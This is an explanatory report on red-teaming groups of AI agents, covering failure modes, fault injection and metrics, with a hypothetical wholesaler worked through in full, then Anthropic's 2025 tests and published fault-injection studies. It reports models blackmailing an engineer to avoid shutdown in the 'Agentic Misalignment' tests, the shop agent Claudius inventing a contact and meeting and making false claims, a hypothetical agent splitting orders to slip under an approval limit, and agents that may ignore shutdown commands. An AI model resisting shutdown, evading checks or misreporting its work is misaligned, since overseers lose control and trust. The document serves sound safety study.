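Reid and colleagues are more specific about what could go wrong. They focus more on unreliable agents than deceptive ones. The six failure modes they describe are not exhaustive, but each comes with a hypothetical example that a red team could turn into a test.

In a *cascading reliability failure*, an agent makes a mistake that is unexpected given its general competence, and other agents act on it. For example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. The procurement agent then places rush orders for materials, the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. In an *inter-agent communication failure*, the message is accurate but the recipient misunderstands it. For example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. The agent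 that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and invites residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout.

*Monoculture collapse* is a common-cause failure, such as when five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss the same new kind of fraud. *Conformity bias* occurs when agents reinforce each other's errors, as in the earlier example of the three reviewers.

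The remaining two are interaction failures. An agent with a *deficient theory of mind* fails to account for what others know or will do. For example, a shop's stock agent orders many retro game consoles to meet a surge in demand, but a pricing agent responds to the same surge by raising the price 250%, and the consoles don't sell. *Mixed motive dynamics* arise when agents have conflicting targets. For example, one agent must keep products in stock and another must save cash. When the cash agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

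The arrangement of the agents affects which failures are likely. Reid and colleagues expect conflicting motives mainly where each agent has its own lasting task, as when every department sets up its own assistant. Where one agent hands out all the work, its mistakes affect all the agents below it, which usually can't see enough of the whole task to notice them.

### Mapping the system

The example here is an invented wholesaler that sells cleaning supplies to hotels. A supplier agent reads emails from suppliers and updates a database of their products, prices and bank details. A stock agent requests purchases when supplies run low, and an ordering agent places the orders. An invoice agent checks each invoice against the order and the delivery note, and a payment agent pays the invoices that the invoice agent has approved, up to a total of £20,000 a week. A human clerk must approve any single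 payment above £10,000.

The red team first writes down what each agent can read and change, and which agents it can message. It compares those permissions with what the agent needs for its job. Then it looks for anything that several agents share, which here includes the supplier database, its login, the weekly budget and the model all five run on. The budget is easy to overlook because no message passes through it, but one large payment can delay a payment to someone else.

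The team should check this map against access settings and logs, because the design documents may be out of date. Adversa AI, a security company, notes that agents can connect to new tools, data sources and other agents while they run. OWASP also warns about pre-authorised connectors between online services, since a compromised agent can use them to trigger actions in other parts of the business.

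A map of connections shows where a fault could travel but does little to explain why a correct action might be dangerous. System-theoretic process analysis, developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, addresses this by treating an accident as a problem of control. The analyst draws who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, she asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, given in the wrong circumstances, given too early, too late or out of order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. An analyst who asks these questions about the payment agent soon finds a case in which it correctly pays a correct invoice for an order that nobody needed. No component has broken down, but the agent receives no information about whether the goods were needed.

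Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), written before agents were in common use, reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries, including system-theoretic process analysis and bow-tie diagrams. It suggested how developers of advanced AI could use each one to assess catastrophic risks in general. A red team can use the same diagrams more narrowly, to decide what to break.

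### Choosing the faults

Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military adopted in the late 1940s, is a good way to get a first list. The team takes each component in turn, writes down the ways it could fail, and notes the effect of each. Many teams also score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. At the wholesaler, a wrong pack size in the supplier database might get 5 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection:

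5 × 4 × 9 = 180.

A database outage might be worse and more common but obvious to everyone, so it would score 6 × 5 × 2 = 60. The wrong pack size therefore comes first. The scores are rough judgements, and a score of 180 does not mean three times the risk of 60. The method also considers only one failure at a time, which is a serious weakness because some accidents, such as Three Mile Island, result from several. A team should therefore also test some pairs of faults, starting with a fault and the failure of whatever should detect it.

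Reid and colleagues suggest tests specific to groups of agents. A red team can give ambiguous instructions to see whether an agent asks for clarification, set two agents contradictory goals, or withhold information that one of them needs. It can add a malfunctioning or hostile agent. It can also interrupt a tool or a channel between agents, cut the money or time available, or suddenly change the agents' operating conditions. Microsoft's (2026) taxonomy of agent failures covers further starting points, such as poisoned tool descriptions.

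These moves include both hostile acts and ordinary breakdowns, since either can set off the same cascade. For example, a pack size may be wrong because a fraudster sent a forged email or because a supplier sent a badly formatted price list. The team should record which cause it is imitating, because it needs to estimate separately how often each one happens.

### Deciding where to inject them

The team could corrupt the pack size by sending the supplier agent a confusing price list, or it could change the database directly. The first option tests the whole chain, but it may take a long time. Suppose that the supplier agent misreads 1 in 50 such price lists, and that 70% of wrong entries lead to a harmful purchase. The chance of harm from one price list is then

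0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, or 1.4%,

and the team would need about 1,000 runs of the full system to see 14 harmful purchases. If it changes the database directly, 20 runs will do. It can test the supplier agent separately on 1,000 price lists, which is much cheaper because the other four agents don't have to run.

This shortcut works only if the planted error resembles one the supplier agent would make. In a real case, the supplier agent might also send the stock agent a message about the "new pack size", which would make the error more convincing. The team should therefore run the complete chain at least a few times and check that the wrong entries it produces look like the planted ones.

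A bow-tie diagram helps the team find other good places for faults. The event to avoid, here an order for goods that nobody needs, goes in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Lines connect each cause and consequence to the event, and the analyst marks the barriers along them. Barriers on the left should prevent the order, while those on the right, such as the invoice check, should limit the damage. The team can place a fault just past one barrier to test the next without waiting for the first to fail.

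The diagram also makes it easy to check what the barriers have in common. The invoice agent compares the order, the delivery note and the invoice. If the stock agent asks for 2,000 boxes because of a wrong pack size, all three documents will show 2,000. The comparison would catch a supplier who delivers too little or charges too much, but it would miss the wrong pack size because the figure in every document comes from it.

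### Clean runs for comparison

Agents make mistakes even when no fault has been planted. To find out which effects the planted fault causes, the team also needs runs without it that use the same orders, prices, starting stock and settings. Agents can respond differently to identical inputs, so the team needs several runs of each kind. Otherwise it may blame the fault for a mistake that would have happened anyway.

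The best-known precedent is chaos engineering. Around 2010, engineers at Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shut down servers in the company's live service, so that their colleagues would build software that kept working when servers failed. The practice that grew out of it resembles a controlled experiment. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, predict that it will stay steady, cause a fault in a small part of the system, and compare that part with one they left alone. They stop the experiment if it starts to harm customers.

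Groups of agents are harder to reset between runs than servers. An engineer can usually restart a server in a known state, but an agent may keep notes from an earlier run. The team has to reset memories, databases and message queues before each run, or a fault from one test will still be present in the next baseline. It also has to keep the configuration fixed. Reid and colleagues warn that changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool in effect produces a different agent. They suggest rephrasing the prompts in some runs to see whether the result depends on the wording.

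Their guide also recommends comparing the system with a single agent doing the same work, a human team, the best possible result where it can be calculated, and the system's own past performance. The single-agent comparison is useful for the wholesaler. If one agent with access to everything would notice the strange order, the division into five roles may be part of the problem.

### What to measure

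Fan-out is the number of components, agents or users affected by the fault. Before the test, the team has to decide what "affected" means. At the wholesaler it could mean an agent that takes an action it would not have taken with the correct pack size, or an outside company that suffers a loss. The average fan-out in the clean runs should then be subtracted:

fan-out due to the fault = average with the fault − average without it.

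Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of effects. A fault that reaches seven agents directly has a fan-out of 7 and a depth of 1. If the fault instead passes from one agent to the next until it has reached all seven, the fan-out is still 7, but the depth is also 7 and there are more places to interrupt it.

Time to detection is measured from the injection of the fault until an alarm or a person reports a problem. Finding the cause can take much longer. In the factory example, Reid and colleagues would show the strange production plans to a human manager and measure how long she takes to trace them to the misread chart, which they call "time to discovery". The same test would measure the total cost of the single wrong number, including materials, overtime and logistics contracts, although their guide otherwise leaves the assessment of severity to the organisation that runs the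 agents.

Here, time to recovery means the time from detection until the system works normally again and somebody has repaired the damage. Correcting the database may take a minute, but the error can remain in an agent's notes or in orders already placed. Some effects, such as a payment to a fraudster, may be permanent, so the team should record them separately.

Most of the evidence is text that someone has to read. Reid and colleagues discuss using a language model as a judge because human readers, though more reliable, are slow. They advise testing the judge against human readers before using it, and again whenever the judge or the system being tested changes. The team should rely more on what agents do than on their explanations, because an agent's stated reasoning may not be what produced its action.

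### Stop rules and confinement

A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, that ends a run. Software should be able to measure the condition, because agents may place hundreds of orders before a person reads the first alarm. If the rule ends a run when spending reaches £50,000, the team knows only that the loss would have been at least that much, and should report it that way.

The table sets out five faults for the wholesaler. All the figures are invented.

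| Fault | Expected spread | Measurements | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack size for gloves changed from 100 to 1 in the database | Stock, ordering, invoice and payment agents, then other suppliers through the shared budget | Fan-out, depth, unneeded spending, time to detection and recovery | £50,000 spent on gloves, or the end of day ten |
| Forged email with a new bank account for a supplier | Supplier agent to payment agent, for every later invoice from that supplier | Share of forged emails accepted, payments to the wrong account before an alarm | Any attempt to reach a real bank or email address |
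| A 60-second delay in every database reply | All five agents, through repeated requests and duplicate orders | Requests per minute, duplicate orders, time to clear the backlog | 1,000 requests a minute, or any slowdown outside the test |
| A faulty ordering agent that marks every order urgent | Payment agent, then suppliers whose invoices have to wait | Late payments, number of times an agent or the clerk questions the marking | Two weekly budgets used up |
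| Wrong pack size, plus the loss of all messages to the clerk | As for the wrong pack size, with a longer delay before anyone reacts | Extra time to detection compared with the wrong pack size alone | £50,000 spent on gloves, or the end of day ten |

The test should run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agents away from other systems. It needs a simulated bank, simulated suppliers and logins that work nowhere else. A copy of the real supplier database would contain real email addresses, so the team has to replace them before an agent writes to one. The team should also look for less obvious connections, such as an account with the model provider that the test agents share with the real ones. Too many retries in the test could use up that account's request limit and stop the real business.

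Someone must be able to stop the whole exercise without relying on the agents to comply. OWASP warns that agents can ignore a software shutdown command, and that a compromised agent may not stop reliably unless the shutdown switch works at the network or infrastructure level. For the wholesaler, this could mean a control that cuts the sandbox's network and power, operated by someone who is not running the test. The team should try this control before the first run.

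Reid and colleagues write that red teaming conflicts with a development team's wish to meet its deadlines. They recommend that the red team be independent or be rewarded for finding real problems. Similarly, the power to stop a run should not belong only to people waiting for its results.

### One fault from start to finish

The wholesaler needs 2,000 disposable gloves. They come in boxes of 100 at £4 a box, so the correct order is 20 boxes for £80. The red team changes the pack size in the database from 100 to 1. The stock agent now requests 2,000 boxes, and the ordering agent buys them for £8,000. The order, delivery note and invoice match, and the total is below the £10,000 that would require the clerk's approval.

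On Friday the payment agent pays the week's bills. They come to £22,920 instead of the usual £15,000, which is £2,920 over budget, so the agent postpones the invoices of three other suppliers, who complain the following Wednesday. The fault has affected four agents and three companies, a fan-out of 7. The chain from the database through the four agents to the suppliers has five steps, so the depth is 5. Detection has taken seven working days.

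Suppose that the team does 20 runs like this and 20 clean ones, each covering ten working days. The payment agent pays for the unneeded gloves in 14 of the 20 runs with the fault. In four others, the stock agent questions a price of £4 for a single glove. In the last two, the ordering agent happens to add other goods from the same supplier, which takes the invoice above £10,000, and the clerk refuses it after three agents have acted on the error. Average fan-out is therefore

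(14 × 7 + 4 × 0 + 2 × 3) / 20 = 5.2.

In one clean run, the stock agent misreads a sales forecast and four agents act on its mistake, so the clean runs average 0.2 agents per run. The fault accounts for the difference of 5 between the faulted and clean averages. An average doesn't describe any of the runs well, because most cascades either run to completion or never start, so the team should report the separate counts too.

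People learned of the error from the unpaid suppliers' complaints. Holding every payment for two days would give people time to react but would also postpone those complaints, so it would help only if combined with something that reveals the error earlier. In three runs, the stock agent had also copied the wrong pack size into its own notes, and it ordered too many gloves again after the clerk had corrected the database.

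The team then tells the ordering agent to compare each order with past orders for the same product, and to hold any order more than five times the usual size. In 20 new runs with the fault, harmful payments fall from 14 to 2. The remaining two came in runs where the agent skipped the comparison, and a fixed rule in ordinary software would have caught them as well. The team also has to repeat the runs without the fault, and in 3 of those 20 the new check delays a large order that a hotel needed. The wholesaler can now weigh these delays against the losses the check prevents.

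The simulation doesn't include warehouse workers, who would probably ask who ordered 2,000 boxes of gloves if they had to unload them. The test therefore exaggerates how long the error would go unnoticed, at least while people still unload the lorries.

### From simulation to real use

Reid and colleagues recommend moving to real use in four stages. Simple simulations give early clues about how the agents interact. Sandbox tests then add realistic conditions without real consequences. Next, a pilot does real work on a small scale with extra controls, and full deployment follows with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, they advise the team to find out why before continuing. This advice is part of the guide's wider concern with whether tests measure what they are meant to measure.

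The extra controls in a pilot can hide the failures it is meant to reveal. If the wholesaler's clerk approves every order during the pilot, she will probably stop the order for 2,000 boxes, and the company will learn little about what happens once she approves only the largest payments. The company could reduce her involvement in steps and, at each step, repeat the sandbox test with that level of supervision.

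Reid and colleagues suggest accounting for the gap between simulation and reality by multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which grows with the team's doubts about the simulation's realism. With the new check, 2 of 20 planted errors (10%) still led to a harmful payment, so a factor of 3 would raise the failure rate used for planning to 30%. The factor is a judgement, and it makes sense only for fairly low rates, since the original 70% would become 210%. It also doesn't account for the size of a cascade.

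Reid and colleagues also say that any agent needs new tests after a software update. In a connected system, the updated agent has to be tested together with the others. If the wholesaler moved its stock agent to a newer model, it would have to repeat the clean and faulty runs with all five agents, because the other four had been tested on orders that began with the old model.

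## Tests of one agent in a whole business or network: Anthropic's work of 2025

The wholesaler with 2,000 boxes of gloves is a hypothetical example. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested models in real environments and close imitations of them, including an office shop and computer networks with dozens of machines. A model's early mistakes in such an environment change the situation it faces later, so small errors can add up in ways that a list of separate questions would not reveal.

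### The progress report of March 2025

Most of these tests came from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which the company says studies the implications of the most advanced models for national security. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reviews a year of the team's work across four model releases. The team wanted early warning when a model was approaching one of the company's capability thresholds. It found rapid progress in cybersecurity and biology but judged that the models did not yet pose a substantially higher risk to national security.

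Much of the evidence on hacking came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the exercises in a public set called Cybench within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later found that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI notes that even the hardest exercises test one skill in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines.

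The Frontier Red Team had already tried to close this gap by working with Carnegie Mellon University to test models on simulated networks of about 50 machines. In March 2025 it reported that no model could succeed unaided, but that Claude and other models could when researchers gave them specialised software tools.

### Networks of dozens of machines

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, to explain why the number of machines matters. Attackers entered two of the company's web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. One server held passwords in plain text, which gave them access to 48 databases. Tests of individual machines might have found the flaw and the passwords, but the damage came from the attackers using both to reach the same data.

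In June 2025 Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon published tests of six models attacking ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One network was based on Equifax's, another was based on the attack on the Colonial Pipeline fuel company, and the rest had layouts common in large organisations. The researchers told each model its goal and left it to work alone. Without special tools, no model completed an attack on any network, and the best result was a single stolen file. With Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general plan into exact commands, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others.

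Singer and colleagues later expanded the test to 40 networks. Claude Sonnet 4 with Incalmo reached at least one important machine or database in 37 of them, compared with three for the same model with the best alternative set-up. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, also succeeded in most of the networks with Incalmo. A developer who tested only the model would have reached a reassuring conclusion that no longer held once somebody connected the right software. This supports testing a system as people will use it, and it is a problem for capability thresholds based on the model alone.

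The unaided models failed partly because their errors built up. In two networks that Singer and colleagues examined closely, between 47% and 90% of the models' commands were irrelevant to any workable attack, and many of the relevant ones contained mistakes. In one pattern, a model set up a search incorrectly, missed a machine's weakness, and moved on instead of repeating the search. Such failures, which Singer and colleagues call cascading, protected the network in these tests.

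The tests also measured how much one machine's security depended on another's. In the copy of Equifax's network, a web server held the logins for 48 databases, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo took the data from all of them in 54 minutes. In the terms used for the wholesaler, the stolen logins had a fan-out of 48 databases and very little depth. Moving the logins to a separate, protected store would have cut the fan-out without any change to the model. Most of the original networks had only one route to the target, so repairing one machine along it would have blocked the attack.

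However, the 48 databases did not need the web server in order to work, so they would have kept running if it had crashed. A map of where an intruder can go next therefore differs from a map of what stops working when something breaks, and a red team looking for cascades needs both. The networks also had no active defences. Nobody was there to notice an intruder or disconnect a machine, so the tests could not measure time to detection and probably overstate how far an attack would get in a well-defended company.

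In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that better models might make toolkits like Incalmo unnecessary, and this has begun to happen. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed its predecessor on Carnegie Mellon's networks, though Anthropic still saw "a critical gap" in its ability to run such operations mostly alone. Anthropic reported in an update that Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded with standard tools in two of five attempts on a network with the flaw from the Equifax breach (discussed in Schneier, January 2026, *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*). On five of nine networks, it still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. By January 2026, Anthropic had also described a real espionage campaign in which AI did much of the work.

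### A simulated water plant

An attack on a water company's computers can affect its pumps and valves as well as its data. In summer 2025 the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, which an outside listing dates to 8 January 2026, reports the laboratory's estimate that Claude cut the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours.

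Speed matters because a red team learns most from repetition. A team could reconstruct twenty different attacks in 60 hours if each took three hours, but would need 40 weeks if each took two weeks, and few organisations would pay for that. The team can also repeat an attack after changing the defences to see whether the change helped.

In one run, a tool that the researchers had prepared for Claude failed, and Claude switched to another known technique that did the same job. Anyone who injects faults into a system with agents should expect that an agent may work around a broken tool, and how it does so may be a more important result than the initial failure.

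Anthropic's account is mainly about the time saved. It does not report how far the attacks spread through the simulated plant or what happened to the water, the results that matter most for systemic failure. The simulation could presumably produce them, since it models the physical equipment as well as the computers.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In "Agentic Misalignment" (June 2025), Anthropic tested whether agents would do harm deliberately. It placed models from many developers in fictional workplaces and gave them a dilemma. In the best-known scenario, models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the behaviour as occurring across the industry. The highest blackmail rate in Anthropic's summary of their work is 96%, for Claude Opus 4.

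The scenarios can be criticised as contrived, because the researchers wrote both the threat and the opportunity for blackmail, and a real office assistant may rarely meet the two together. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic says such simulations are meant to provide "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". Once researchers have a specific example of misconduct, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. This is a good answer as long as people treat the 96% as proof that the behaviour is possible, and not as an estimate of how often agents blackmail anyone in real use.

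Anthropic reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in the test. But a perfect score can be misleading if the training resembled the test too closely. When Anthropic trained a model on very similar scenarios, the blackmail rate fell, but the model did no better on a broader set of tests that the training had not imitated. Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training that included such scenarios, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training on examples in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on the best of the imitation scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much data.

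Anyone who fixes a cascading failure can make the same mistake. For example, the wholesaler's check for unusually large orders would miss an error that only doubled every order.

Models from different companies behaved alike, which is the most interesting result for systemic failure. Anthropic thinks its own models' misconduct came mainly from their initial training on large amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to remove it because it consisted mostly of conversations without tool use. If other developers' safety training had the same gap, agents from several companies could share a weakness. Choosing a monitor from a different model family, as Anderson advises, would then provide less independence than it seems to.

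### A month of shopkeeping

These tests used a simulated environment, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that ran a real shop. For about a month, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers over Slack. It could search the web and email wholesalers, whose part Andon Labs secretly played. Andon Labs also sent people to restock the shelves. A full record of the business would have been too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius kept notes on matters such as cash flow.

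Claudius was instructed to make a profit, but it lost money. Some of its mistakes were isolated. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online in the US, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Other mistakes led to more mistakes. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, colleagues began to order metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a large number and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the business's value. Staff also talked it into issuing discount codes, and other customers cited those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted. These concessions led to more, and Claudius eventually gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

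Claudius also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although by one employee's estimate they made up 99% of its customers. If it bought an item for $8 and added a 25% markup, the price would be $10, and the discount would reduce that to $7.50. A shop could reasonably use either the markup or the discount, but together they would lose 50 cents on nearly every sale of that item. When the employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A tester who ended the test at the announcement would have wrongly recorded the problem as fixed.

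On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff replied that a language model could not wear clothes or make deliveries, and Claudius sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded an invented meeting with that team, in which it was told that the whole affair was an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff and went back to work.

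Claudius had to explain its own earlier output, and each correction led it to make another false claim. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or exactly how it ended. The set-up may have contributed, since it deceived Claudius in some ways, for instance by telling it that customers were writing by email. The episode seems to have done little damage, but only one agent was involved, and people were watching. Anthropic warned that similar events could have "cascading effects" in an economy with many such agents, especially if they ran on similar models and tended to go wrong for similar reasons. The common-cause argument makes this forecast plausible, but Project Vend had not tested it.

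One month in one office is too little data to estimate a failure rate. Anthropic did not run a second shop under the same conditions for comparison, and its employees were not typical customers, since they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

### A manager, a colleague and some procedures

In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase, in which Claudius had better tools and ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for purchases itself, so a human had to be involved.

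Anthropic also gave Claudius two fellow agents: a manager called Seymour Cash and a colleague called Clothius, which designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a diagram that puts Cash at the top and shows it communicating over Slack with the other two agents and with human staff. Cash set targets, and Claudius had to report to it.

Cash, the manager, was supposed to stop Claudius's giveaways. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash succeeded by those two measures, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many, so it refused only about one in nine. Some of the requests may have been sensible, so this is not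 the share of bad requests that it caught. Anthropic still concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of its manager.

Cash's figures were not always reliable either. In one message it gave the quarter's revenue as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, and the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The $63.55 error hardly matters for a snack shop, but an agent that sets prices according to its manager's targets has no obvious reason to check the manager's arithmetic.

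Anthropic thinks a simple procedure helped more. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Customers then faced higher prices and longer waits, but Claudius could keep its promises. Clothius also did well and made a profit on many of its products. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear separation of jobs, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Perrow would have recognised the principle. Here it improved the agents' everyday work, but nobody planted a fault to test whether the separation would contain it.

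Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. The shop also expanded to New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco. It is hard to tell which changes improved the results, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and procedures over the same period, with no clear boundary between the two phases, and its employees were also growing tired of asking for discounts.

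Claudius remained easy to fool. A member of staff claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the organisation had voted to name the new chief executive "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it. Claudius confused naming the agent with choosing the chief executive, and announced that Mihir was now in charge. The project's staff had to take back control. Cash's rules required the chief executive's approval for all financial decisions, so a stranger who obtained the post in the same way might have been able to approve almost anything. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters attack the set-ups from both phases, and they too found ways to get things for free.

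Of Anthropic's 2025 tests, this second phase best shows how a fault might pass between agents. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither Claudius nor Cash objected, and Cash began drawing up terms. Another employee then told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. As manager, Cash was supposed to be a second check, but it missed the same problem as Claudius. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The two agents also led each other astray, and sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", each responding to the other's enthusiasm, until Anthropic rewrote their instructions.

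These episodes are suggestive, but they are anecdotes about two agents. Anthropic could have measured how readily errors spread from one to the other by planting a wrong cost price in Claudius's records and counting how often Cash acted on it, first with both agents on the same model and then with Cash on a different one. That test would still have revealed little about larger groups, because the shop had only three agents. Anthropic examined larger groups in experiments published in August 2026.

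## Experiments that inject faults and hostile messages into groups of agents

Unlike Project Vend, experiments by other researchers have planted errors in groups of agents set up for the purpose. Most of the groups have two to six agents and work on exercises with known answers. The experiments are therefore more useful for explaining how a fault spreads than for predicting how far it would spread in a large company.

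### One unreliable agent in a team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems, which had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Two were chains, in which messages travel one way, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. Two were flat, with agents replying to one another. The other two were hierarchical, the researchers' term for structures such as a pair of debaters who argue about an answer before a judge decides.

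The researchers created faults either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it did its job but added subtle mistakes, or by leaving the agent alone and changing its outgoing messages. By default, they put errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in those messages. Changing the messages gives exact control over the number of errors, while a rewritten agent is less predictable. GPT-3.5 tended to lose track of its instruction to make mistakes when other agents asked for corrections. GPT-4o followed the instruction better and did more damage. With GPT-4o, rewritten agents reduced average performance by 18.2%, compared with 11.3% for changed messages.

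Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the chains, across programming, arithmetic, translation and grading other models' answers. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2%, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures. Programming fell most, by 22.6%, and translation least, by 4.7%, probably because one wrong line can break a whole program, while most of a translation is still usable with an odd word in it.

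The results also depended on the faulty agent's position. In one chain, programming accuracy was 26.8% with a faulty coder but 22.0% with a faulty product manager, which gives the coder its instructions.

Obvious errors often did less harm than subtle ones. Agents coped better with broken syntax than with errors such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. When the share of bad lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems improved, because other agents noticed the problem and asked for a correction. In one conversation, the correction also removed an older bug that nobody had planted. A red team that plants an obvious error may therefore learn only that the agents can spot errors of that kind.

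Huang and colleagues also tried two defences. They told every agent to challenge what it received, and they added an inspector that checked and corrected all messages. In a three-agent programming chain, a rewritten coder had reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3. With both defences it rose to 75.0, which recovers

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) ≈ 96%

of the loss. But only one agent was faulty at a time, so the inspector itself always worked as intended. The result doesn't cover an inspector that shares the coder's blind spots.

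### Lost, late and incomplete messages

Scores like these measure the final damage but not the path a fault took. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) followed individual messages through 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, using DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. In the basic chain, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and a fourth agent makes the final decision. The researchers deleted messages, delivered them too late, removed part of their content, inserted false information or replaced them with old messages.

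The experiments injected 15,882 faults. The fault changed later steps in 89.4% of runs, and 80.2% of all runs failed. Still, 1,457 runs succeeded even though the fault had changed later steps. A red team should therefore measure how often faults spread separately from how often they cause harm.

The researchers repeated the tests with two other layouts. Their flat layout is the same chain with a direct link added from the worker to the agent that makes the decision, and their hierarchical layout has a supervisor and a worker. Under faults, the success rate was 53.0% for the flat layout, 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchical layout. Changing to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

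The direct link helped because it carried a second copy of the evidence. When the worker's message to the verifier disappeared, the flat layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the chain's. When a fault struck before the worker had produced its evidence, both routes were missing the same evidence, and the advantage was less than one point. The overall figure of 53.0% depends on the choice of faults, because five of the six fault conditions struck after the worker had finished, when the direct link could help, and none affected that link. In a smaller follow-up that corrupted every route at once, all 18 flat runs failed.

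Agents could also recover from missing information if they had another chance to collect it. Website administration often requires an agent to look at several pages in turn. In 110 runs with DeepSeek, one observation was lost before it reached the group. The agents later obtained another usable table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed.

About a fifth of the failures with complete records were silent, meaning the workflow carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The share rose to 76.2% when messages had lost part of their content, but no failure was silent when the worker's message disappeared entirely. The direct link prevented many visible failures but hardly any silent ones, which fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs. An operator who judged the new layout by the number of alarms would see a large improvement and could easily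 miss the remaining silent failures.

Two features of the design make the success rates look especially low. For some tasks, a correct answer counted as a failure if the required evidence had not arrived. The basic systems also lacked protections that ordinary software often has, such as resending a lost message. In a separate test, resending messages and suppressing duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated. For damaged evidence, the system instead had to check the content and fetch it again from a sound source.

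### Why the rankings disagree

The 2024 study's results support using a hierarchy and the 2026 study's results support avoiding one, but the two studies use the same labels for different arrangements.

| Label | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One-way messages along a line; largest losses | One-way messages along a line; almost no successes |
| Flat | Agents reply to one another; middling losses | A chain with a direct link from worker to decision-maker; by far the most successes |
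| Hierarchical | Several agents try the same sub-task and a higher one compares their answers; smallest losses | A supervisor gives the task to one worker and checks the evidence; almost no successes |

In both studies, the best layout gave the final decision-maker more than one version of the information. The judge in the 2024 study received input from two debaters, but the supervisor in the 2026 study received input from only one worker, so in this respect the 2026 hierarchy was a short chain.

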